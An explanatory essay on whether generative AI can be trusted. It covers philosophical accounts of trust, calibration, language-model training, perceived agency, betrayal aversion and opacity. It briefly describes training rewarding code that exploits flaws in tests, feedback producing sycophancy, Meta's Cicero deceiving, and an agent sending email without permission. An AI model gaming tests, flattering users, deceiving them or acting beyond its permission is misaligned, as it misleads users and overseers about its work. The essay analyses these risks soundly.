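# Opacity, Betrayal and Harm: The Case Against Trusting Generative AI, and the Replies

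## What trust is and how generative AI works

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or actions from patterns learned in training. The most familiar kind is the chatbot built on a language model, while newer systems called agents also use tools and carry out tasks for users. People turn to these systems for facts, advice, help at work and company, and scholars disagree about whether they should trust them. Critics have three concerns. Nobody can fully follow how a system gets from a question to an answer (opacity). The system, or the company behind it, may work against the person using it (betrayal). And people who trust it wrongly can lose money, health or sound judgement, sometimes with nobody clearly answerable for the damage (harm). Defenders reply that people trust plenty of things they do not understand, that trust can rest on a track record or on the institutions around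 a system, or that it is enough to trust a system with reservations and be ready to stop at signs of trouble.

Part of the disagreement is about what "trust" means. *Caveat Usor*, a short philosophical paper on vigilance towards AI, distinguishes "trust enthusiasts", who hold that people can and should trust AI once developers have made it trustworthy, from "trust sceptics", who think that only people can be trusted and that we should speak instead of relying on machines. Agreeing on a definition would settle only some of this dispute, because the sceptics also make the substantive point that someone who trusts expects something a machine may be unable to give.

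### Reliance and the extra factor

*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys the philosophical debate and treats trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, as a commuter does with a bus that always comes on time. A patient relies on a physician's training in the same way, but a patient who trusts the physician also expects the physician to act in the patient's interest, and thinks the physician ought to. A physician who fails a patient may therefore owe an explanation or an apology, whereas it makes no sense to demand an apology from a car that will not start. Most philosophers accept this two-part structure but disagree about what the extra factor is.

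One influential view is that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other's goodwill. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) points out that people often keep relying on those they no longer trust. After someone has poisoned food in a local shop, customers may still have to buy there. They can rely on security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for profit, but they trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on him to want them unharmed. Baier also describes Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never kept his hours for their sake. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as accepted vulnerability to another's possible but unexpected ill will, or lack of goodwill. By that standard, a user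 who counts on an AI company's fear of lawsuits to keep its chatbot accurate relies on the company without trusting it.

Baier also noticed that trusting someone usually means giving them some discretion, within limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well. The example fits software agents fairly well, since an agent with access to someone's files or bank account can do damage by doing more than the user assigned.

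Baier wrote that the trusting can be betrayed "or at least let down", though many later writers treat every breach of trust as a betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* examines the neglected case of being let down without being betrayed. A journal editor whose author misses a deadline has reason to feel let down. If the author finishes the promised article and sends it to a rival journal, the editor may feel betrayed, because their joint enterprise called for loyalty. The distinction matters for chatbots because a false answer about a train time and an answer slanted to favour the maker's business partner are both failures, but only the second raises a question of loyalty.

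Some philosophers doubt that goodwill is what separates trust from mere reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* recounts that people seem to trust strangers without presuming goodwill in them, and that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Katherine Hawley proposed instead that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who habitually brings too much lunch. A co-worker who eats the leftovers relies on the colleague but has no claim to the food. If the two regularly eat together and discuss the next day's meal, the colleague may have taken on a commitment, and the co-worker can reasonably feel betrayed if left hungry. For Hawley, to distrust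 someone is to believe that they have a commitment and refuse to rely on them to keep it. A University of St Andrews summary, *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, adds that not counting on friends for champagne five days a week does not mean distrusting them.

Hawley's account has counterexamples too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one from Andrew Kirton, about an enlisted sailor in the water after his ship had sunk. He trusted the rescuers to break their commitment to save officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats, and he felt betrayed when they kept it. Still, Hawley's account has an advantage when applied to AI, because it requires only that someone has a commitment and acts in accordance with it, whatever their motives. Baier's account raises the question of whether a chatbot can have any goodwill towards its user, which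 is hard even to investigate on present evidence. Under Hawley's, we can ask instead who has promised what to whom, and a company can make promises through its advertising and terms of service. Whether the software itself could hold a commitment is a separate question. Karen Jones, another philosopher of trust, wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, though she allowed that these might be "natural or artificial".

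Researchers who measure trust often start from a model from management studies. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. They argue that this willingness depends on the truster's general propensity to trust and on how the truster sees the other party in three respects:

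- Ability is skill within a particular domain. A brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to call an important customer.
- Benevolence is the wish to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Someone faithful only to profit at any cost lacks it, unless the truster happens to approve of that principle.

Mayer and colleagues illustrate the model with an employee choosing a mentor. An able and honest manager with no attachment to the employee might use a confession of mistakes for the company's benefit, while a kind but incompetent one could wreck the employee's career by accident. Predictability is not enough for trust either. Employees can predict that a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news will do it again, and for that reason they don't bring him any. Applied to a chatbot, the model separates judgments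 that a single score for "trust in AI" combines. For example, a person may think a system very able but its maker indifferent to users. The definition also requires the truster to see the other party as acting with a will of its own. People vary in how far they see chatbots that way, and this may affect how they react when a chatbot fails, since some research finds betrayal aversion, a special reluctance to risk being let down by an agent.

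In all these accounts trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, and trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever is trusted. Either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without medical qualifications and whose patients very probably trusted her. Prejudice, conversely, leads people to withhold trust from those who deserve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, whose object really is trustworthy. Alemi's patients may have had justified trust that was not well-grounded. So could a user whose chatbot gives fifty good answers in a row and then invents the fifty-first. A survey that finds high public trust in AI therefore does not by itself show whether AI deserves that trust.

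### Calibrated trust

In much of the empirical work, researchers set aside goodwill and commitment and study whether people rely on AI when they should. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how well a system performs on the task at hand. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) describes two ways trust can be miscalibrated. Under-reliance is rejecting useful AI despite credible evidence that it performs well. Over-reliance is following AI, or delegating to it, despite evidence that it is unreliable or biased.

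Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts all 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. The user's overreliance on wrong answers is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The denominator is 20 because the measure counts only the answers the user should have rejected. The table compares this user with two others who see the same answers.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Overreliance | Underreliance |
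|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nearly everything | 80 | 15 | 75% | 0% |
| Is more suspicious | 60 | 5 | 25% | 25% |
| Accepts 80 answers at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% |

The random user accepts 80% of the answers from a system that is right 80% of the time, so their overall trust matches its accuracy exactly. Yet this user does worst of the three, because they accept answers without regard to which ones are right. Good calibration therefore has to work answer by answer, or at least topic by topic. Which of the other two users does better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The suspicious user avoids 10 wrong answers but rejects 20 right ones, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is surely true for a drug dose, but it may not be for a dinner recipe.

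These percentages measure outcomes, whereas Irlenbusch's definitions depend on the evidence a person had. If nothing distinguished the 20 wrong answers from the correct ones, a user who accepted them may have been unlucky rather than careless, and the fault may lie with the system for giving no warning. Irlenbusch also notes that people sometimes reject AI on principle, for reasons of dignity or agency, and no accuracy figure makes that a mistake.

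Calibration is also hard to reconcile with ordinary trust, which involves some willingness not to check. Someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home, but then secretly follows the car, has stopped trusting. According to *Caveat Usor*, trusting an information source means no longer questioning what it delivers in some domain, but a sensible truster remains disposed to start questioning again when signs of malfunction appear. This disposition can coexist with trust because it is not an active search for errors. However, it helps only if there are signs of an error, and often there are none when a falsehood is fluent.

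### Training a language model

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage pushes the model towards a target that partly overlaps with truth and with the user's interests.

Developers begin with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and an enormous body of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares this forecast with the token that actually followed and adjusts the numbers to raise that token's probability, repeating this over trillions of tokens. The usual penalty for a forecast is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the actual token. If the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the network gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.6, the penalty is about 0.51. At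 0.9 it would have been about 0.11. When someone later uses the model, the software picks a next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

That penalty depends on how well the network predicts text, whether or not the text is true. On average it is lowest when the forecasts match the frequencies in the text, so if three in ten writers say that Australia's capital is Sydney, and nothing in the context distinguishes them from the others, the best forecast gives Sydney a probability of 0.3. The network still learns many facts, because much of what people write is correct and facts help with prediction. But when the training text contains little information about something, such as an obscure person's birthday, the network still assigns probabilities to plausible dates and may well give the user one of them. This is one source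 of hallucination, the term for a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. Learning to predict text also doesn't make a model loyal to anyone. Its training text includes the words of both honest advisers and swindlers, and a model that predicts well can imitate either.

A model at this stage continues text and makes a poor assistant. Developers next train it on examples of good answers and then use human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*. In a common version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and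 the training program makes the kinds of answers that score highly more likely. This last step is called reinforcement learning.

Human feedback makes models far more useful, and it can improve accuracy where raters know the subject or take time to check. But it directly rewards approval, and raters may prefer a false answer that reads well to a true one full of caveats, or an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them. Training can therefore produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. As for loyalty, raters usually follow the developer's guidelines, so models are trained toward the developer's idea of a good answer. A company that wants repeat customers has reason to please them, but Baier's shopkeeper has the same motive, and a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking might benefit the company more than it benefits them.

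Developers also apply reinforcement learning to tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests. The reward then depends on correctness, but only as far as the check can detect it. Code that exploits a flaw in the tests gets the same score as code that works, so training can reinforce cheating as well as skill. Many questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to leave a job or a marriage, have no answer that a program could check.

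After training, the business that offers a chatbot usually adds standing instructions, which users often cannot see, and may connect the model to a search engine or a company database. A search engine can correct outdated information. Hidden instructions can make the system safer, or bias its advice towards what the business sells.

A model can be loyal and highly reliable even though no stage of its training guaranteed either. But nobody wrote the rules the finished network uses to answer, and nobody can simply read them off its billions of numbers. Some philosophers, including defenders of computational reliabilism, think this matters less than it seems. Computational reliabilists hold that evidence of a system's reliability can justify belief in its outputs, even if nobody has examined its internal workings.

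Several kinds of evidence are relevant to the dispute. Philosophical argument can clarify whether trust in a machine makes sense, but it cannot establish error rates. Experiments show how people respond to AI under controlled conditions, and tests of models show how the systems behave when researchers probe them. Surveys record what people say they believe and do. Incidents and lawsuits show that a harm can happen, but they seldom show how often it does.

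## Perceived agency and the fear of betrayal

An exchange in the *Academy of Management Review*, a journal of management theory, brought together the concerns about opacity, betrayal and harm. Vanneste and Puranam (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, proposed that people's trust in an AI system depends partly on how much agency they see in it. Killoran, Park and Kietzmann (2024) criticized the paper six months later in *Delineation of Reasoning, Intentional Disclosure, and the Potential for Harm*, and Vanneste and Puranam replied in *Trust and Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

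Perceived agency is the degree to which people see a system as able to think, plan and act for itself. The theory doesn't depend on whether the system really has these abilities, because a user's belief that it does is enough to change their behavior. An earlier working-paper version of *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency* points out that research on trust between people assumes the trusted party has agency, while researchers who study technology don't assume this and speak of "confidence" in a machine instead. AI falls between the two, because people usually see it as more agentic than other technologies but less agentic than humans.

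In *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, an article for the business school INSEAD's magazine, INSEAD Knowledge, the two theorists explain why trust requires some agency. If a person has no choice but to do something, nobody needs to trust them to do it. They also explain why modern AI seems to have agency. Older programs followed fixed rules written by their designers, whereas a neural network learns from data and behaves less predictably, and people tend to read that unpredictability as intention or free will. People are also more likely to assume agency when they don't understand how a system reaches its conclusions, so the theory treats opacity as one cause of perceived agency.

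Some evidence suggests that people place AI in this middle ground, though rather low in it. In a study that Sentience Institute (2025) summarises, 975 people rated 26 AI and non-AI entities, and on average they gave the AI systems less agency than ants but more than inanimate objects. That average covers many kinds of system, and someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for a year might rate its agency much higher. People also seem to find it natural to talk about trusting AI. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a preprint whose participants thought it made sense to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

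### How perceived agency changes trust

Vanneste and Puranam describe three causal pathways from perceived agency to trust. In the one based on ability, a system that seems to think and plan makes both itself and its designer look more capable, so people find both more trustworthy. This is plausible, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites research in which greater capability, including autonomous and complex actions, tended to inspire trust. But people may judge ability more directly from results. *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a thesis on robots, chatbots and voice assistants, found that users may be more likely to base trust on how well an agent performs than on its human-like looks or behaviour.

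Seeming able is also only part of seeming trustworthy. The model of Mayer and colleagues separates ability from integrity, and a software agent can show one without the other. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that when an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user has to judge whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether it did the job correctly. If an agent writes an excellent email but sends it without permission, the user may think it more capable but trust it less.

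How much agency an AI system seems to have also affects whom users judge. They treat a system with little apparent agency as its designer's instrument and ask whether the designer deserves trust. If the system seems to have a lot of agency, they judge the AI itself, because they hold it responsible for what it does. As INSEAD Knowledge puts it, "The more animated the puppet, the less noticeable its strings are."

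This shift can raise or lower trust, depending on whether the maker or the system looks better. Suppose a user puts the chance of good service at 0.7 when judging by the maker's reputation, and at 0.5 when judging by the system's own behaviour. If the system seems like a mere tool, the user might give the maker's reputation four-fifths of the weight and arrive at 0.66. If it seems like an agent and the weights are reversed, the estimate falls to 0.54. For an impressive chatbot from a company with a bad name, the same shift would raise trust.

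The remaining pathway is betrayal aversion, which makes people more reluctant to risk being let down by an agent than to risk the same loss by chance. Vanneste and Puranam argue that the more agentic an AI system seems, the more people expect a violation of their trust to hurt, and so the more reason they need to trust the system.

### Betrayal aversion

Economists can measure betrayal aversion by asking how likely a good outcome must be before someone will take a risk. Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015), in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, put this question to 56 students in two versions of a game. A player could take a safe $10 or take a risk that would lead to either an even split or a worse result for the player. Another student had decided the outcome in one version, and a lottery with the same odds decided it in the other. A player who cared only about money would demand the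 same minimum probability of an even split in both.

On average, the students required a 53.5% chance of an even split when a person had decided, and 49.4% when it was left to chance. But individual students varied widely. The 44.6% whom the researchers classed as betrayal-averse required a 65.4% chance with a person and 41.4% with a lottery. Another 32.1% were more willing to take the risk with a person than with a lottery, and the rest made no distinction. If people differ as much in their feelings about AI, making a chatbot seem more agentic could put off some users, attract others and make no difference to the rest.

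The history of the idea also raises a difficulty for the theory. Aimone and colleagues trace it to a consumer study in which participants chose between two cars that differed only in their airbags. With one airbag, the risk of dying in a serious accident was 2%, and with the other it was 1%, plus a 0.01% risk of being killed by the force of the airbag itself. The second car is safer, and the researchers explained reluctance to choose it as aversion to betrayal by an object that is supposed to protect the driver.

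If people can feel betrayed by an airbag, which they don't see as an agent, then the feeling doesn't depend on perceived agency alone. The same researchers found that participants saw more betrayal in treason by a military officer than in treason by an orchestra conductor. Both have full agency, but the officer has a duty to protect the country. By analogy, a chatbot sold as a guardian of the user's health might arouse a stronger fear of betrayal than an equally lifelike one sold as a game character. That would fit Hawley's account of trust, in which commitments matter more than motives.

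People do not typically seem to feel betrayed when other machines fail. *In AI We Trust* gives the examples of a computer that will not turn on and a lift that is out of order. These machines fail to provide a service, whereas the airbag causes the harm it was meant to prevent. Vanneste and Puranam may be right that agency adds to the expected hurt, but testing their claim would require holding the system's promised role constant.

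### Why the net effect can go either way

Greater perceived agency can raise or lower trust overall, because it makes a system look more capable but also makes a breach of trust more painful. A small model shows how, using numbers chosen for illustration, not taken from an experiment.

Let *p* be the chance, as the user believes it to be, that the system will serve them well. Let *G* be the gain if it does, *L* the loss if it doesn't, and *B* the extra psychological cost of feeling betrayed. The user trusts the system if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

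*pG* > (1 − *p*)(*L* + *B*)

Rearranging this gives the lowest chance of good service that the user will accept:

*p* > (*L* + *B*) / (*G* + *L* + *B*)

This threshold corresponds to the minimum probability that Aimone and colleagues measured. With *G* and *L* both at 10 and no betrayal cost, the threshold is 10/20, or 0.50. A betrayal cost of 5 raises it to 15/25, or 0.60. The table applies these thresholds to a plain tool and to several more agentic assistants.

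| System | Believed chance of good service (*p*) | Gain and loss (each) | Betrayal cost (*B*) | Threshold | Does the user trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tool | 0.55 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Agentic assistant | 0.58 | 10 | 5 | 0.60 | No |
| Agentic assistant that seems much abler | 0.65 | 10 | 5 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Agentic assistant, higher stakes | 0.58 | 100 | 5 | 0.51 | Yes |

The user trusts the plain tool but not the agentic assistant at 0.58. They believe the assistant is three percentage points more likely to serve them well, but its threshold for trust is ten points higher. The user would trust the assistant if the betrayal cost were below about 3.8.

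With stakes ten times larger, a betrayal cost of 5 hardly matters. But that cost may not be fixed, because being cheated out of one's savings presumably hurts more than being cheated out of lunch. If the betrayal cost grew in proportion to the stakes, the threshold would stay at 0.60. The model also leaves out the shift in judgement from designer to AI, which would change *p*.

Companies often give assistants a name, a gender and a voice, hoping to increase trust. INSEAD Knowledge warns that this can backfire, since the features that make a system seem capable and benevolent can also make people worry more about betrayal. Vanneste and Puranam write in the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency* that success at the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, may coincide with a decrease in trust.

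Studies of human-like design have had mixed results. *From AI to Probabilistic Automation* reports a survey of 954 people who read descriptions of fictitious AI products. Overall, they were no more likely to trust products described in human terms than products described without them. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that human-like design led people to see the system as more human, but its effects on trust varied around the world.

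These results are compatible with the theory, but also with the simpler view that human-like wording hardly matters. Because the theory allows trust to rise, fall or stay the same, any one of these outcomes gives it little support. To test it, researchers would have to measure how capable people think the system is and how much they expect a betrayal to hurt, and see whether the two together predict trust.

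They would also need to decide what counts as perceived agency. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) separates the belief that a model can reason and plan from the belief that it has experiences such as emotions. A user could think a chatbot is very clever but has no feelings. Vanneste and Puranam define agency in terms of thinking, planning and acting, so their theory is about the first belief, but a warm voice or a human name may mostly encourage the second.

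### The critique and the reply

Killoran and colleagues call their article an "extension" of the theory, so they seem to want to add to it rather than reject it. According to *Trust and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, their concerns are the opacity of AI systems, their capacity for betrayal and the harm they might do. Each bears on the theory differently, because each is primarily a fact about AI systems, whereas Vanneste and Puranam write about what users believe about them.

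The reply's discussion of opacity covers what leads people to perceive agency in AI and how opacity differs from explainability. A system is explainable to the extent that someone can explain to people, in terms they understand, why it produced a particular output. A bank whose credit model is too complicated for anyone to trace may still be able to tell a rejected applicant, correctly, that the model would have approved a smaller loan. Conversely, a customer who can't read code may have no explanation of a program's output, even if the program consists of plain rules that are open to inspection.

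The distinction matters to the theory because people tend to see agency in what they don't understand. A good explanation might therefore make a system seem less like an agent, even if its workings remained just as opaque. On this theory, that would reduce the fear of betrayal, but it might also make the system seem less capable. The form of the explanation could also matter, because a chatbot that explains how it "weighed" a user's options sounds as if it had been thinking, while an account of which inputs changed the output makes a system sound like a mechanism. So there is no reason to expect explanations to always increase trust in AI systems. Everett and colleagues describe the evidence on whether interpretability increases trust as mixed.

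On betrayal, the reply discusses Cicero, a system Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, which has shown that it can deceive. In the model above, *B* stands for the pain of betrayal, and a user who would feel none can set it at zero. But a system that can deceive may also be less likely to give good service, so even that user has a reason for caution.

Deception also interferes with learning. Vanneste and Puranam's theory covers how people update their trust over time. Normally, a user can revise *p* after seeing how well a system has served them, but a deceived user may mistake a bad outcome for a good one and trust the system more the next time.

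The loss *L* in the model is only what the user expects to lose, so it can leave out harm that the user underestimates or that falls on other people. If a manager relies on a chatbot to sort job applications, its mistakes may harm a rejected applicant, and that harm does not affect the manager's decision unless the manager chooses to consider it. A theory of the manager's trust could therefore predict the decision correctly and still omit its most serious consequence.

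### Whether the trust is deserved

People's trust in something does not always match how trustworthy it is. One reason, according to Everett and colleagues, is that people infer trustworthiness from limited cues, some of them irrelevant. Vanneste and Puranam's theory is about these perceptions, so it may explain why someone trusts a chatbot, but it cannot be used to determine whether that trust is warranted.

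This is easy to see in the model, because *p* is only the user's belief. Suppose the plain tool in the table actually serves users well just 40% of the time. A user who trusts it loses an average of 2 per use. Suppose the agentic assistant serves them well 80% of the time. A user who believes *p* is 0.58 and refuses the assistant gives up an average gain of 5, even after allowing for the pain of betrayal. Both users make a mistake while behaving as the theory predicts.

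The theory can still help identify bad reasons for trust. If people see more agency in a system because they don't understand it, and see more ability in it because it seems to have agency, then they may trust it more because they understand it less. That is a bad reason for trust, because lack of understanding is not evidence of ability. A defender of AI can argue that it is sometimes reasonable to trust a system one doesn't understand, but it would be odd to argue that not understanding it is a reason to trust it.

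The shift from judging the designer to judging the AI is open to a similar objection. A more lifelike voice doesn't reduce a company's control over its chatbot. The company still chooses the training and the hidden instructions, and it may still profit from slanted advice. A user who forgets about the company because the chatbot seems independent overlooks some of the most relevant evidence.

It is harder to say whether betrayal aversion is a mistake. It can lead people to reject the option with the better odds, as in the airbag study. But the pain of betrayal is real, and avoiding pain is a sensible aim. The aversion also seems to do some good in dealings between people. Aimone and colleagues describe an experiment in which trusted players betrayed others more often when the victims would not find out. The experimenters suggested that these players felt freer to betray when they knew they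 would cause no emotional harm.

It isn't clear that this protection carries over to AI. A company may treat its users better if it fears their anger and the loss of their business. But if users blame the chatbot, they will direct some of that anger at the software instead of the company. Perceived agency might then increase the fear of betrayal while making that fear less effective at protecting users.

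INSEAD Knowledge accepts that whether anyone should increase trust in AI depends heavily on context. Designers could adjust a system's apparent agency to win over people whose unfounded scepticism keeps them from benefiting from it, or to make people more cautious when they rely on it too much, as researchers have documented in some medical applications. To know which adjustment is needed, designers need evidence about how well the system performs, which a theory of perceptions does not supply.

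Even with that evidence, changing a system's apparent agency is an imprecise way to correct misplaced trust. Removing a chatbot's human name might make users more suspicious of all its answers without helping them tell which are right, so that they accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

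## Must a system be understood to be trusted?

Nobody can fully explain how a large language model produces its answers. Philosophers disagree about whether testing and experience can make up for that when someone is deciding which of a chatbot's answers to accept.

### Three kinds of opacity

People call a system opaque for at least three reasons. Its computation may be too complex for anyone to follow, it may come with explanations that users cannot check, or its maker may keep facts about it secret.

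Philosophers have mostly discussed complexity. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys coined the term "epistemic opacity" in work on computer simulation, according to the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026). Durán and Pozzi illustrate the idea with a neural network halted partway through a calculation. No person or team could take in the state of the whole network at that moment, and working out the previous or next state would be extremely hard.

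Engineers often try to explain a complex system with a second, simpler program that approximates it. If a medical system predicts that a patient has flu, a program called LIME can report that sneezing and a headache counted towards the prediction and that a lack of fatigue counted against it. A doctor can judge whether those symptoms are good evidence of flu, but cannot tell from the report whether the medical system relied on them. Durán and Pozzi point out that the explaining program may contain mistakes or favour its owner's interests. Another program could check it, but that program would need checking too. A chatbot that explains its own answer raises a similar problem. The explanation is more text from the same model, and it may lack faithfulness, meaning that the stated reasons may not match what produced the answer.

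Secrecy is easier to fix, at least in principle. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, notes that companies can show their proprietary algorithms to outside experts, whereas a large neural network may stay opaque even to them. For some purposes, disclosure would be enough. If a company has instructed its chatbot to recommend a partner's insurance, a customer who reads the instruction learns why the advice is suspect, even though the network is still opaque.

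### The argument from opacity

Von Eschenbach argues that opaque AI cannot supply what trust requires beyond reliance. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has good reason to trust a system with a task only if they have good reason to believe both that it is competent and that it would act on their behalf.
2. To have good reason to believe that it would act on their behalf, they need some understanding of how and why it does the task.
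3. Nobody has that understanding of an opaque system.
4. So nobody has good reason to trust an opaque system.

He supports the second premise with an example. An investor who is strongly committed to fighting climate change gives money to a broker, who earns a good return by investing it in coal and oil. The investor may justifiably feel betrayed, especially if the broker knew about the commitment. The broker's competence did not guarantee that the broker would invest in a way the investor could accept.

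However, the investor could discover the problem by reading a list of the investments, without knowing what the broker was thinking. The same is sometimes true of software. Von Eschenbach discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US courts have used to predict whether offenders will reoffend. ProPublica reported that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk much more often than white defendants. Later analysts questioned ProPublica's conclusions about racial bias, but both sides could argue from the tool's results. So what a system does can give people some evidence of whose interests it serves.

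The understanding von Eschenbach asks for is also fairly modest. A patient who trusts a doctor needs to know enough about a particular decision to see that it was competent and in the patient's interest, but doesn't need to know the biology of the disease. People usually can't understand even this much about a neural network's decisions, so he recommends that they consider the wider system of designers, operators, doctors and institutions around the AI. A patient can trust a doctor, who trusts a technician, who can interpret the available explanations.

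This is a sensible description of a good hospital, but it applies less well to someone using a chatbot alone, with no doctor or technician in between. Even in the hospital, someone in the chain must have evidence about the AI. If the technician's evidence is mainly test results, the patient's trust still depends on a track record, though one that a competent person has examined.

### Trust based on a track record

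Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, accepts that some kinds of trust plausibly require explainability but argues that those kinds are not appropriate for AI. He thinks the kinds that are appropriate do not require it. In effect, he rejects the first premise of the argument from opacity because it applies to machines a requirement that only makes sense for people.

In an interview for ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), Baron distinguishes two kinds of trust. Someone who trusts a friend to look after a cat may expect the friend to act out of goodwill or obligation, and so needs some idea of the friend's motives. Baron thinks it is a mistake to expect such motives of current AI, which in his view has no mind capable of goodwill. A more moderate kind of trust is relying on something without constantly questioning it. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* gives the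 example of a climber who puts worries about a rope out of mind.

Baron thinks a sound inductive basis is enough for this moderate trust, meaning enough experience of how well the system works to predict how well it will work next time. He imagines someone finding an alien device in a field and discovering, over time, that it is excellent at recommending recipes to suit their tastes. Nobody can explain the device, even in principle, yet it seems perfectly reasonable to keep using it. Similarly, researchers can measure the accuracy of a diagnostic system without looking inside it, by comparing its diagnoses with the diseases patients turn out to have, and they can repeat the comparison in different countries.

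Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Fan holds that opacity makes these systems inappropriate objects of trust, however good the inductive evidence. Robertson sides with Baron and argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. Thomas Mitchell (2025) defends the narrower claim that opacity should not entirely prevent people from trusting AI, though there may be other reasons not to trust it.

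Scientific practice gives Baron and Mitchell some support. Crooked Timber points out that physicists used certain Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result by repeated random sampling, even though the simulations were in practice inscrutable. If opacity alone made it unreasonable to rely on a system, those physicists were wrong to use the simulations, which is hard to believe.

The alien device is an easy case, though, because its owner tastes every dish and soon knows whether the recommendation was good. If it wasn't, the usual result is a bad dinner. Someone who asks a chatbot how a pension rule applies to them may not learn for twenty years, if ever, that the answer was wrong. Even after using the chatbot hundreds of times, they may have almost no inductive basis for trusting it about pensions. Baron's argument therefore works best where people get prompt and accurate feedback,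 or where somebody else has tested the system and published the results.

A track record is also weaker evidence of loyalty than of skill. If the aliens had built the device to win its owner's confidence and then poison him, its record would look the same up to the last recipe. The record should therefore include situations in which the user's interests differ from the maker's, such as a question about a rival company's product. The possibility of betrayal doesn't make it reasonable to suspect every helpful machine.

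Baron says explanations make it easier to rely on a system, and that a person needs a useful explanation to challenge a decision, for instance when a government department uses AI to calculate a debt. He also suggests that society might be morally healthier if people insisted on understanding complex systems, even at some loss of efficiency.

### Computational reliabilism

A success rate alone can mislead, so defenders of opaque systems need to say what else counts as evidence of reliability. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed computational reliabilism for this purpose in *Grounds for trust*, which is about computer simulations. They named four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness tests, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.

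Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the theory to machine learning. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true outputs across an appropriate range of cases. Evidence of this tendency comes from "reliability indicators", which Durán sorts into three types.

The first type is technical performance. Engineers look at error rates, how the system handles unfamiliar data and whether it uses methods that have worked before. They can compare a program's forecast of how a disease will progress with the records of earlier, similar patients. Past failures also count. The inadequately tested software of Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses. The machine's error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to keep a software fault from harming patients. If a new machine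 had the same flaws, people would have reason to doubt it even before it hurt anyone.

Durán's second type of indicator is the system's connection to established scientific knowledge and practice. He illustrates it with a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on over 1,850 identity photographs to label people "criminal" or "non-criminal". It was about 95% accurate, but accuracy fell to 48% when the researchers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, which suggests that the original network had found some real pattern in the photographs. But crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network included nothing from criminology or psychology. Durán concludes that the network's label does not justify believing that a person is a criminal. He also uses this type of indicator to explain why a system can be reliable in one place but not another. He describes IBM's Watson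 for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, as successful in the United States, though he notes reports that IBM had exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors.

The third type is scrutiny by a community. In 2020, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and it identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Other scientists warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, particularly in people with poor immunity. The original team accepted this limit, and further laboratory work supported their main idea. Durán thinks the debate made the system's output more credible because it established when the output applied.

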